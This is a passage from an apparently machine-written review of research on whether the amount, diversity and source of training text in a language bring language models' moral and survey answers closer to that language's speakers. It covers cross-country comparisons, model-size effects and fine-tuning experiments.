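| Models | Two versions of GPT-4 | 19, many of them small |
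| Languages | 21 | 107 |

Both findings could be right, because the amount of text may affect how well a model imitates people without affecting its own choices. A model needs information about Ethiopia to answer as an Ethiopian would, and more text may well provide it, but choosing between a boy and an elderly man requires no facts about any country.

### Better ways to measure the text

Website counts can change for reasons unrelated to the amount of text. In W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), German's share fell from 6.0% in January 2019 to 2.0% in January 2022, and was back at 6.0% by February 2026. The method or sample probably changed, since it is unlikely that so many German websites disappeared and returned. A threefold change matters little on Kazemi and colleagues' logarithmic scale, where English has about 500,000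 times as many websites as Hausa. Small shares are a bigger worry because they are hard to check. For example, W3Techs' *Usage of Hindi as content language broken down by CSS frameworks* (2026) gives Hindi's share only as "less than 0.1%".

OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), from an organization that studies languages on the internet, estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, with an average of five languages each. A count that assigns each site to one language misses the other versions of these sites.

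Common Crawl, a nonprofit that collects web pages, is a better source because many developers train their models on its data. It uses software to identify each page's language and publishes each language's share. Its October 2026 collection holds 2.16 billion pages. English usually makes up nearly half of a monthly collection, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media, where people may argue about morals more freely than on company or government sites.

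Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages*, list each language's share of Common Crawl alongside Llama 3.1 70B's average score on translated tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics in 21 languages. The logarithm of the share accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in these averages. The model scored 79% in English, which made up 45% of the pages, and 66% in Latvian, which made up 0.12%. Text in related languages also seems to help. The model scored 75% in Swedish, with 0.63% of the pages, but only 70% in Polish, with 1.68%.

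These tests don't measure values, but they suggest another explanation for Kazemi and colleagues' result. A model that is poor at Amharic will make mistakes on Amharic survey questions even if it has learned a good deal about Ethiopian values. Researchers could check this by adding simple comprehension questions in each language and seeing whether agreement still rises with the amount of text among languages where the model scores equally well on those questions.

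The best measure would be the number of words a model was trained on in each language, after filtering. Some developers of open models publish this number. No study of moral agreement yet seems to have used such figures, or Common Crawl shares, to compare many languages within one model. Researchers more often compare models trained on different mixtures of languages, as Libovický did with the Europe-focused EuroLLM and the Chinese model Qwen.

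### What else differs between the countries

Kazemi and colleagues say that their findings are correlations and that they did not control for national wealth or cultural similarity to rich countries. Both could matter a great deal, because people in richer countries put more text online.

Wealth is hard to separate from online presence. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) had four models estimate what people in 125 countries believed about the share of their compatriots who would give money to fight climate change. Internet use accounted for 8% to 24% of the variance in the models' errors, and national income per person for 11% to 27%. Powdthavee and Geiger attribute the pattern to unrepresentative training data, but wealth predicts the errors just as well as internet use does.

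Wealth may also affect people's answers in ways that models fail to predict. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, had four models predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 WVS respondents in 64 countries. The models' errors were generally larger in poorer countries with less internet use. Income made a bigger difference to people's satisfaction in less developed countries, but its effect on the models' predictions was nearly the same everywhere. More text in a language might correct this mistake if it describes how money affects people's lives, but having more text doesn't guarantee that it will.

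A simple calculation shows how much wealth could matter. The *partial correlation* between errors *E* and text *T* estimates how closely they are related among countries of equal wealth *W*:

*r*(*E*,*T* given *W*) = [*r*(*E*,*T*) − *r*(*E*,*W*) × *r*(*T*,*W*)] / √[(1 − *r*(*E*,*W*)²) × (1 − *r*(*T*,*W*)²)]

In Kazemi and colleagues' result for GPT-4o, errors and the amount of text in a language correlate at −0.66. If, hypothetically, errors and wealth correlated at −0.65, and text and wealth at 0.80, the partial correlation between errors and text after controlling for wealth would be −0.31. Text would then account for about 9% of the variance in errors that wealth leaves unexplained, whereas it accounts for 44% of the total variance when wealth is ignored. With 21 languages, a correlation of −0.31 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Controlling for press freedom and other factors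 as well would leave even less variation from which to estimate the effect of text, so isolating that effect would require more languages or a different study design.

**Distance from Western norms** could create a correlation between agreement and the amount of text even if a model had learned nothing from local text. A model that gave American answers for every country would make more errors where people's values differ more from Americans', and many of those countries have little text online. Several survey studies found larger errors outside the West even when the prompts were in English. Researchers could test this explanation by scoring the average American survey answers against every country's, using the same rule they used for the model. If those errors also rose as websites became scarcer, the original correlation would be poor evidence that local text helps.

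GPT-4o made fewer errors for Swahili and Hindi than their website counts predicted. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that this is because English is widespread in Kenya and India. If so, the number of Swahili websites would understate the amount of relevant text.

Who writes online affects what a model can learn from any amount of text. Online writers differ from everyone else in age and class. Kazemi and colleagues point out that in some low-resource settings, people respond to the media more by text or voice message than in website comments, and that radio carries a wider range of language than the web does. A language can therefore have plenty of public moral debate that never reaches a training corpus.

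Changing the language while keeping the country the same avoids many of these problems. *NaijaFacts* (2026) does this with factual questions about Nigeria, Britain and the United States, asked in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Models' accuracy fell in that order, from English to Yoruba. Except for Pidgin, accuracy was higher in languages with more Wikipedia articles. Pidgin has only about 1,600 articles, the fewest of the five, but models can largely understand it through English.

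Switching from English to Yoruba lowered accuracy by 22 to 24 points on the British and American questions, but by only 9 points on the Nigerian ones, because models knew less about Nigeria even in English. So a model may do poorly because it doesn't know much about a country, or because it fails to use what it knows when the question is in another language. Kazemi and colleagues changed the country and the language together, so they couldn't separate these two causes.

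The second problem has also become much smaller in the best models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 kept nearly all of their British and American knowledge in the Nigerian languages, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 kept about a third. If survey answers follow the same pattern, the link that Kazemi and colleagues found in 2024 may be weaker in today's leading models. But facts are easier to carry between languages than values, because the correct answer to a factual question, such as the capital of Nigeria, is the same in every language.

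### Bribery, taxes and the rule of law

Living with corrupt or reliable institutions might also affect what people write. Where officials routinely demand bribes, people may write more forgivingly about paying one than people in Denmark do. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested whether models' moral judgments reflect such differences. Six models rated behavior such as bribery and tax evasion from 1 to 5 in nine languages, including Danish, Swahili, Hindi and Bengali.

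For each pair of languages, Powdthavee measured how far apart the models' ratings were. He compared this with an institutional distance based on standardized scores for corruption (*c*), the rule of law (*l*) and press freedom (*f*):

distance between languages 1 and 2 = √[(*c*₁ − *c*₂)² + (*l*₁ − *l*₂)² + (*f*₁ − *f*₂)²]

Nine languages make 36 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because each language appears in eight of them. Powdthavee therefore used a Mantel test, which shuffles the languages thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled data produce a correlation at least as strong as the real one.

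The prompts in the first study named the institutional problem, for example by asking about an informal payment to an official for a permit. The correlation was 0.376, which was not statistically significant, and the language of the prompt accounted for less than 0.2% of the variance in ratings. The second study added versions that left the problem unstated, and the correlation for these was 0.158, which was also not significant.

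The correlation rose to 0.517 and became significant only when Powdthavee left out Chinese. The models' ratings in Danish and Chinese were nearly the same, although these languages are the furthest apart in institutional conditions. Ratings in Chinese and Hindi differed widely despite similar institutional conditions. Powdthavee suggests that post-training pulls Chinese answers toward Western views, and that DeepSeek, the only Chinese model in the test, also restricts what it will accept on sensitive subjects.

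Those explanations are plausible, but Powdthavee found the exception after seeing the results, and with only nine languages, removing any one can change such a correlation considerably. He treats the result as a hypothesis for a new study. Hindi also fits the theory poorly, because it produced the most permissive ratings on the institutional questions even though Bengali had the worst corruption score.

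The study has no human ratings, so it measures how the models' answers differ between languages rather than how well they agree with speakers' views. Those differences could correlate strongly with institutional conditions even if the models exaggerated how much Bengali speakers tolerate bribery. To check for such exaggeration, researchers would need to give the same scenarios to people in all nine languages.

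## Comparing models trained on different language mixtures and at different sizes

Kazemi and colleagues compared languages within one model, so they couldn't separate the effect of having little Amharic text from the effects of other differences between Ethiopia and Germany. Comparing several models with the same group of people avoids this problem. If one model comes closer than another to the answers of 300 Egyptians, Egypt's wealth, its press laws and the wording of the survey can't explain the difference, because they are the same for both models.

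The difficulty is that models differ from each other in many ways. One difference is size, meaning the number of *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A model can have more parameters without having learned from more text. Here are three typical comparisons:

| | Parameters | Language mixture | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B and 70B | Ten times as many in one | Same | Similar |
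| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B and mT0-XXL | About the same | Different | Different |
| GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | Unpublished | Unpublished | Different |

The two LLaMA-2 models allow a fair test of size, but none of these pairs fairly tests the effect of the language mixture. Comparing each model with both Egyptians and Americans helps a little, because a generally weak model should match both groups poorly, while extra Arabic text should mainly improve the match with Egyptians.

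### Egyptians and Americans

AlKhamissi et al. (2024), in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared four models that differed in training languages and size. All four date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores don't describe current models. The study matched 303 Egyptian respondents to the World Values Survey with American respondents of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. The models answered 30 questions as each of these people, in English and Arabic, with four wordings of each question.

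A model earned partial credit for answers close to the person's own:

score = 1 − |model's answer − person's answer| / (number of options − 1)

On a question with four ordered options, an answer one step from the respondent's scored 2/3. If the options had no order, only an exact match counted. AlKhamissi and colleagues left out questions on which the paired Egyptian and American respondents agreed, because those can't show whether a model distinguishes between the two countries. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

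| | Main training languages | Egyptians, asked in English | Egyptians, asked in Arabic | Americans, asked in English | Americans, asked in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | English | 47.1 | 50.2 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | English | 48.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |
| AceGPT-Chat | English, then Arabic | 46.2 | 49.5 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
| mT0-XXL | Many languages | 45.2 | 46.7 | 53.2 | 57.8 |

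LLaMA-2, AceGPT and mT0 each have about 13 billion parameters. When they answered in Arabic, their scores for Egyptians were in the order their training languages would suggest. AceGPT, which is LLaMA-2 with further training on Arabic and English, scored highest, followed by mT0 and then LLaMA-2. GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher than AceGPT despite being trained mostly on English, but it is far larger, and even a small share of a very large corpus can contain a lot of Arabic.

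When the questions were in English, the order of the three smaller models changed, and LLaMA-2 came closest to Egyptians' survey answers. The extra Arabic training text seems to have helped only when the questions were in Arabic.

The results for mT0 are harder to explain. Its answers matched Americans' answers 4.6 points better in Arabic than in English. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to the "curse of multilinguality", the loss of quality when a model divides its capacity among many languages. That could explain why mT0 scored poorly overall, but not why it matched Americans better in Arabic. It matched Egyptians better in Arabic when partial credit was given, but better in English when only exact matches counted.

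The models trained on more Arabic also matched the two populations more evenly. Averaged over both languages, LLaMA-2 matched Americans 16.8 points better than Egyptians, while the gap was 9.6 points for mT0 and 5.0 for AceGPT. The gap narrowed mainly because the match with Americans got worse. Compared with LLaMA-2, AceGPT was 1.5 points closer to Egyptians and 10.3 points further from Americans.

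Erratic answers could also narrow the gap, because a model that answered at random would match neither population well. AceGPT's answers were the least consistent across the different wordings. There is no score for random answers to compare with, but the Egyptian scores look low, since always choosing the middle option on a question with five ordered options would earn at least 50.

The advantage of asking in Arabic also depends on which questions are included. GPT-3.5's gain from Arabic was 3.1 points when AlKhamissi and colleagues left out the questions on which the paired respondents agreed, but 0.8 points when they included them.

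Across all the models and both countries, the match was better for people with more education and people from higher social classes. Only 7 of the 303 pairs had low education, so the scores probably overstate how well the models would match Egyptians as a whole.

### Does better Danish mean closer agreement with Danes?

Other things being equal, a model trained on more Danish text should be better at Danish. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models that are better at a language also agree more with its speakers. They studied three of Google's Gemma 2 models (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They measured ability in each language with tests of skills such as reading comprehension.

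Danish and Dutch are useful for testing where models' values come from because each is spoken mainly in one country, although Dutch is also a main language of Belgium. If models learn values from the text in a language, their answers in Danish should resemble Danes' answers, even though Danish makes up a small share of the training data. If post-training, which is mostly in English, matters more, their answers should be closer to Americans'. English and Portuguese are less useful for this test because people in several countries write in them.

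Rystrøm and colleagues didn't ask the models for their own opinions. They had each model imagine a researcher interviewing ten representative citizens about a topic, such as divorce, and summarize what each one said. The prompt named no country. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labeled each imagined reply as for, against or neither. The *value polarity score* is the proportion in favor:

value polarity score = replies for / (replies for + replies against)

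If seven imagined citizens are in favor, two are against and one is neither, the model's score is 7/9, or 0.78. The human score is the proportion of survey respondents who take the favorable side. Agreement is the rank correlation between the model's scores and the human scores over 35 topics, so it measures how closely the model's ordering of the topics matches people's.

They then fitted a regression, which estimates how agreement changes with one factor while holding the others constant:

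agreement = *α*(model) + *β*₁ × self-consistency + *β*₂(family, language) × language ability + error

The term *α* allows each model its own starting level. The slope *β*₂ is how much agreement rises with language ability, and the regression estimates it separately for each family of models in each language. For Gemma, the slope was positive and statistically significant in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, it varied:

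| | Gemma, lowest and highest ability | OpenAI, lowest and highest ability | OpenAI's slope | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37–69 | 60–88 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Portuguese | 37–64 | 72–87 | 0.089 | 0.10 |
| Danish | 30–66 | 67–74 | 0.009 | 0.89 |
| Dutch | 40–65 | 60–72 | −0.19 | 0.004 |

Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language ability may improve agreement only up to a certain level. The smallest Gemma model was poor at Danish, so it had much more to gain than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

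A simpler explanation for some of these results may be that the models differed too little in ability. OpenAI's models differed by only about 8 points in Danish, which makes any effect of ability hard to detect. They differed by 28 points in English, the only language in which their slope was significantly positive. A narrow range of ability doesn't explain the negative slope in Dutch, but each slope is based on just three models, so one unusual model could produce it.

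A model's self-consistency predicted its agreement with human surveys better than its language ability did, with a coefficient of 0.62. Rystrøm and colleagues measured self-consistency by correlating a model's value polarity scores across repeated answers. Resampled human survey responses scored between 0.66 and 0.84 on the same measure, and all the models scored lower.

Some of this relationship is automatic, because random variation in either set of scores lowers the correlation between them. As a rough guide,

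highest correlation to expect = √(model's consistency × human consistency)

If consistency is 0.3 for a model and 0.8 for humans, their agreement would reach only about 0.49 even if the model's underlying values were exactly right. The best agreement in the study was about 0.4. A more consistent model can therefore score higher without having learned anything more about Danes.

In the trolley study, by contrast, the more consistent models tended to score worse. That study measured agreement by straight-line distance, which penalizes models that nearly always take the same side. The other study used correlation, which penalizes models whose answers are noisy.

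In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to Americans than to Dutch people. In Danish, three were closer to Americans than to Danes, and in Portuguese, none were closer to Americans. The Dutch results fit the idea that English text or English post-training outweighs local text, but the Portuguese results don't. These differences are hard to measure because people's value polarity scores correlate at between 0.7 and 0.95 for most pairs of the countries studied, so a model that reproduced American opinion perfectly would still agree fairly well with most of these populations.

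### Models made in China

Chinese people differ from Americans on many questions of value more than Danes do, and Chinese companies now make some of the leading models. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models the MFQ-2 and 19 WVS questions about what is justifiable. The models included Kimi K2, Qwen3 and Claude Opus 4, all from 2025. The human answers came from about 500 people per country for the MFQ-2 and more than 2,300 per country for the WVS.

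Haslett and colleagues adjusted each respondent's ratings for any general tendency to rate high or low, then measured how similar the models' answers were to each person's. After this adjustment, their measure is equivalent to a Pearson correlation.

All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the WVS questions, this gap in similarity averaged 0.30 and was only about 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models than for the American ones. On the MFQ-2, the gap did not differ significantly between Chinese and American models. Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese reduced the gap only slightly.

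The MFQ-2 result is harder to interpret because even the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. This can happen if Chinese respondents differ more from one another, since any single set of answers will then match theirs less closely. But every model's answers were closer to the Americans' by a much larger margin than the Chinese average was, and the problem didn't arise with the WVS.

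Haslett and colleagues mention an earlier study in which Chinese models expressed more collectivist values than American ones. Its only human sample was 30 Chinese university students, so it couldn't show which country's people the models resembled.

These results count against the simple claim that training a model on more text in a language brings its answers closer to those of the language's speakers. Chinese models have probably learned from more Chinese text than American ones, yet their answers are hardly any closer to Chinese people's. But Haslett and colleagues grouped models by the country where the company is based, not by measured amounts of text, and a Chinese company can train its models largely on English.

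### Does a more diverse corpus help?

The early work by Hämmerl and colleagues gives little evidence that training on more languages improves agreement. The table shows how closely moral scores from XLM-R, their multilingual model, and from the single-language models correlated with people's ratings of the same actions.

| | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual model | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
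| Single-language models | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The multilingual model did better than the single-language model in Chinese and worse in Czech, with smaller differences in the other languages. The Czech-only model was trained on about 18 times as much Czech text as the multilingual model, which could explain its advantage. But the Arabic-only model had more than four times as much Arabic text and did no better. The study used the same human ratings for every language, and the raters did not include a group of Arabic or Czech speakers, so the correlations measure a general sense of right and wrong rather than agreement with each language's speakers.

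Hämmerl and colleagues also used an older version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, comparing models with human samples from Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States and China. Neither the multilingual model nor the single-language models reproduced the human patterns. The multilingual model's scores were somewhat more alike across languages than the single-language models' scores, which is weak evidence that learning many languages together blends their values.

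Some apparent moral differences were mistakes about vocabulary. The multilingual model rated the German for "pure poison" as good, probably because the German word for poison, *Gift*, looks like the English word "gift". In Czech, it rated sentences about murderers positively and sentences about generous people negatively. The Czech-only model avoided most of these errors. Models have improved a lot since then, but similar errors could still occur in languages with very little training text.

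*Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compared three families of models trained on clearly different language mixtures. LLaMA-2's corpus was about 90% English, Qwen's was mainly Chinese and English, and BLOOMZ's was more balanced, with 30% English. Each family's corpus lacked some of the 16 languages tested.

They looked at the models' internal states instead of their answers. For a concept such as harmfulness, they took pairs of opposite texts, such as instructions for making breakfast and instructions for making a bomb. The average difference between the internal states for the two kinds of text gives a direction, *v*:

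*v* = average of (*r*⁺ − *r*⁻)

Here *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the lists of numbers that represent the two texts inside the model. The model counts as recognizing the concept in a new pair if *v* · *r*⁺ is greater than *v* · *r*⁻, meaning that the first text lies further along the direction *v*. Random guessing would be correct half the time.

Every model averaged at least 65% in every language known to be in its corpus. The lowest result came from the smallest BLOOMZ model in Chichewa, a language of southeastern Africa that made up 0.00007% of its corpus. The largest BLOOMZ model exceeded 81% in ten of its 12 languages. Models also had some success in languages that weren't in their corpora, presumably because they had learned related languages.

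Xu and colleagues then used the direction learned in one language to recognize the concept in another. In LLaMA-2 and Qwen, this worked mostly from high-resource languages to low-resource ones. In BLOOMZ, it worked more evenly both ways, except for the languages with the least text. Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa each made up 0.5% or less of BLOOMZ's corpus, and their directions also had the least in common with those for other languages.

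The study doesn't measure whether models agree with people. Xu and colleagues machine-translated English datasets and kept the English labels, so a model could recognize Swahili text that English speakers would call harmful and still disagree with Swahili speakers. The evidence for Qwen is also partly circular, because its developers named only English and Chinese as training languages and Xu and colleagues inferred ten others from how well the model handled them.

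BLOOMZ is also the clearest counterexample to the claim about diversity. In Choenni and Shutova (2025), *Self-Alignment*, five models completed 237 statements based on WVS questions, such as "Religion is _ to me", by choosing between two words. An item counted as misaligned unless all ten of a model's replies matched the majority answer in the country. With English prompts and American answers, the results were:

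| | Misaligned items |
|---|---|
| Command R 35B | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49% |
| BLOOMZ 7B | 83% |

BLOOMZ also had the most misaligned answers in every other language it was tested in, including Greek, Vietnamese and Turkish. But Command R, the other model built to be multilingual, did best in English, so multilingual training alone can't explain the result.

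The scoring rule heavily penalizes inconsistent models. A model that gives the majority answer 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of doing so ten times in a row. Choenni and Shutova note that BLOOMZ was less consistent than the others. They also ran it at a temperature of 1.0, which allows more variation than the 0.3 they used for Command R. Mistral also ran at 1.0 and did well, so temperature can't be the whole explanation.

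Both exceptions could also come from post-training rather than from the number of languages the models had learned. BLOOMZ comes from the same project as mT0, the model that broke the pattern in Egypt. The project fine-tuned both on a large collection of language tasks, whereas most of the models that did better were tuned for conversation.

This model family did better in other studies. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a review of the field, describes a 2024 study of moral questions in more than 40 countries. In that study, BLOOM, the model underlying BLOOMZ, did better than the older GPT-2 and OPT, though it still missed many moral subtleties. The evidence on diversity is limited, and almost all of it comes from models that developers have since replaced.

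### More parameters or more text?

Larger models often agree better with people, but this doesn't by itself show that more training text in a language improves agreement, because a larger model may simply learn more from the same text. LLaMA-2 7B and 70B were trained on the same mixture of languages, so if the 70B model matches Egyptians' survey answers better, a larger share of Arabic can't be the reason.

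Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, conclude that scale and instruction tuning can improve agreement. This is a separate study from EvalMORAAL, though it uses the same WVS and Pew questions. For openly available models, they compared the probabilities of opposite English sentences, such as ones calling divorce in Egypt "always justifiable" and "never justifiable":

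moral score = log *p*(approving sentence) − log *p*(disapproving sentence)

They averaged this over five pairs of moral terms and correlated the results with the survey answers. Some of the correlations were:

| | Parameters | WVS | Pew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 0.01 | −0.26 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 7 billion | −0.31 | −0.42 |
| Gemma 9B | 9 billion | 0.44 | 0.57 |
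| Falcon 40B | 40 billion | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | −0.33 | −0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Qwen 72B | 72 billion | −0.08 | −0.06 |

These figures don't show a benefit from size. Gemma 9B did far better than three models about eight times as large, and GPT-2 did better than its larger version. Across all 16 open models with a WVS result, the correlation between agreement and the logarithm of size is about −0.04. Instruction tuning doesn't guarantee good agreement either, since Llama 3.3 70B was tuned to follow instructions and still agreed poorly.

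The evidence that larger models agree better with surveys comes largely from OpenAI's models, whose correlations with the WVS were between 0.47 and 0.54. But Mohammadi and colleagues asked those models directly for a rating, because OpenAI doesn't provide the probabilities they needed. The better results could therefore come from the question format. They acknowledge that the two kinds of score aren't directly comparable and that they can't separate the effects of size, tuning and training data.

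I am also wary of the strongly negative correlations. Taken at face value, a correlation of −0.60 means Llama 2 70B tends to rate behavior as more acceptable where people condemn it more. It seems more likely that the sentence probabilities poorly measure what the model would say if asked.

Comparisons within one model family are fairer because the models have more in common. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) tested five Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Agreement with survey answers rose with size, except at 1.5 billion. Prompting in Chinese or German also increased agreement with the matching population more in the larger models than in the smaller ones. So size may affect how well a model uses what it has learned in a language.

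The effect of model size can also depend on the moral question. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate their agreement with statements about utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. The statements were only in English, and the scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some statements concerned *impartial beneficence*, such as a duty to give away money one doesn't need, and others concerned *instrumental harm*, meaning harm to some people for the greater good.

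| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 3.22 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model from the same company | 4.21 | 2.11 |

The larger model was much closer to people on beneficence but much further from them on harm. Larger Llama 3 and Yi models were also closer to people on beneficence than smaller ones. The human averages come from only 282 people, most of them college-educated, but Marraffini and colleagues cite a Latin American study of more than 15,000 people with similar results.

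Results on other tests are equally mixed. Takemoto's 2026 study of 75 model configurations found that larger models came closer to people's preferences worldwide on trolley problems. In Münker's questionnaire study, however, the smaller of the two Qwen models came closest to human answers among the six models tested. Takemoto's study is the best evidence that size helps on average, but he didn't compare languages.

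Even if larger models consistently agreed more with the surveys, that wouldn't show whether training data matters. A larger model might match Swahili speakers' answers more closely without any more Swahili text, and a small model might improve a good deal if it were trained on more. To separate the effects of size and training data, researchers would need to keep the number of parameters and the post-training fixed and change only the training text.

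## Experiments that change the training

To test whether training text causes a model's moral answers to agree with human surveys, researchers have to change the text it learns from, keep everything else the same and see whether its answers change. Comparisons between finished models, or between languages, can't show causation.

### The ideal experiment

Ideally, researchers would train several models from scratch, keeping the design, number of parameters and post-training the same and varying only the amount of Swahili in the pretraining corpus. They would then ask each model the same moral questions in Swahili, in several wordings, and compare the answers with those of a national sample of Swahili speakers.

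One copy should get extra text in another language, because a model may improve with more training of any kind. In this invented example, lower misalignment scores are better:

| | Misalignment with Swahili speakers |
|---|---|
| No extra text | 0.70 |
| Extra English text | 0.64 |
| The same amount of extra Swahili text | 0.55 |

Extra Swahili text lowers the score by 0.15, but extra English text alone lowers it by 0.06, so only 0.09 of the drop is due to the text being in Swahili. Researchers would also have to train each version of the model more than once, since two models trained on the same data can differ by chance. To test the effect of diversity, they would keep the number of Swahili words fixed and draw them either from one kind of source or from many.

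Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar ideal experiment for political questions in *State media control influences large language models*. They say they couldn't run it because companies don't disclose how they train commercial models, and training many large models from scratch costs too much.

None of the experiments below uses this design to study moral agreement. They all further train a pretrained model, and several measure political slant or accuracy against labels instead of comparing the model's answers with those of a human sample.

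### State-controlled text and answers about China

Waight and colleagues' own experiment, published in *Nature*, comes fairly close to the ideal in its method. They started with Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, and gave copies of it up to 64,000 more Chinese documents of one kind:

- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, on similar topics and from the same period
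- ordinary Chinese web pages, without any documents from the first two groups

Every copy then got the same post-training in English. The researchers asked the models 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and had GPT-4o judge whether each copy's answer was more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's. If the extra text had no effect, GPT-4o would pick the copy's answer about half the time.

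After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the copy gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Training on the other two kinds of text also made answers more favorable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on web pages answered yes, while the copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

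All three groups of documents were in Chinese, and each copy of the model was trained on the same number of them, but the copies' answers shifted by different amounts. The differences must therefore come from what the documents contained, which is a problem for the simple claim about quantity.

The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, and less to Korean, which shares fewer characters and word pieces with simplified Chinese. Text in one language can therefore change a model's answers in another, and the writing system partly determines which languages are affected.

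The experiment has no human sample, so it doesn't measure agreement. If Chinese survey respondents also speak favorably of their government, the scripted news could have brought the model closer to them. The questions are also political, and models may learn slogans about a ruling party more easily than attitudes to divorce or euthanasia.

The method probably exaggerates the effect on an ordinary model. The Chinese documents came at the end of training, and the most recent training data tends to influence models more. To save computing power, the researchers also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They got similar results with Llama 3.1, but say they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

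Their other studies make it plausible that something similar happens in commercial models. In a widely used collection of web text, 1.64% of the Chinese documents overlapped heavily with state-coordinated news, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. When GPT-3.5 answered questions about China in both languages, human judges found the Chinese answer more favorable 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 53%, close to chance.

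Waight and colleagues then tested four commercial models on 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less free a country's media, the more the models tended to favor its government when answering in the local language rather than English. The researchers note that this is only a correlation, though they later found it again with newer models. For moral questions, it suggests that text that increases a language's share of a corpus can reflect a government's views more than those of the language's speakers.

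### The same text in different languages

In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) did nearly the reverse, changing the language of the text while keeping its content the same. They trained mT5-small, a multilingual model with 0.3 billion parameters, on matching sentences in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. The sentences came from Wikipedia, the Bible and the Quran. In a separate test, they used English news articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets.

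Choenni and colleagues tested the model in 13 languages before and after changing its training. They used the same kind of World Values Survey (WVS) statements that Choenni and Shutova later used, in which the model fills a gap with one of two words. For each statement, they recorded the probability the model gave the first word, then calculated the rank correlation between these probabilities and the share of survey respondents who took that side.

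Training on as few as 2,000 sentences changed between 7% and 43% of the model's answers. The language of these sentences mattered little. On average, 14% of the changes in a test language occurred with only one training language, and the rest occurred with at least two.

Choenni and colleagues compared the answers with those of people in four countries. The table shows how the correlation changed in each country's own language, averaged over the four training languages.

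| | After Bible text | After Quran text |
|---|---|---|
| German, compared with Germans | +0.11 | +0.18 |
| Urdu, compared with Pakistanis | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| Serbian, compared with Serbs | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Vietnamese, compared with Vietnamese people | −0.14 | −0.15 |

Only the German answers moved closer to those of the language's own speakers, although the model had seen no additional German. The Tagalog answers moved closer to those of people in all four countries, with correlations rising by 0.11 to 0.26, even though Tagalog is not a main language in any of them. These gains can't come from learning local values, because the added text was in other languages and translated from the same scriptures. The correlations were still low after the gains.

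Choenni and colleagues trained the model on Farsi and Korean and tested it in both languages, but they did not report whether its answers moved closer to those of Iranians or South Koreans. That comparison would be the most useful one for the claim about quantity.

A small test of language diversity compared models trained on 10,000 sentences in a single language with models trained on 2,500 sentences in each of the four languages. After training on four languages, the pattern of similarities between the model's answers in different languages was closest to the pattern of similarities between the countries. Variety may therefore help a model keep languages distinct, at least if the model is small and starts out with weak agreement. This doesn't mean that its answers in any one language come closer to those of that language's speakers.

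### Whose judgments, and in which language

Choenni and colleagues used general text, but other researchers have trained models directly on moral judgments, which shows more clearly whether the source of the judgments matters.

*Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?* (Jinnai, 2024) used two collections of short moral scenarios labeled right or wrong, one by people in Japan and the other, ETHICS, by English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. For example, the Japanese collection labels being addicted to gambling as wrong, but GPT-3.5 answered that it involved no moral error.

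Jinnai translated each collection into the other language and trained three Japanese models on 14,000 examples from each of the four versions. The table shows the models' average accuracy on new scenarios from the Japanese collection, in Japanese.

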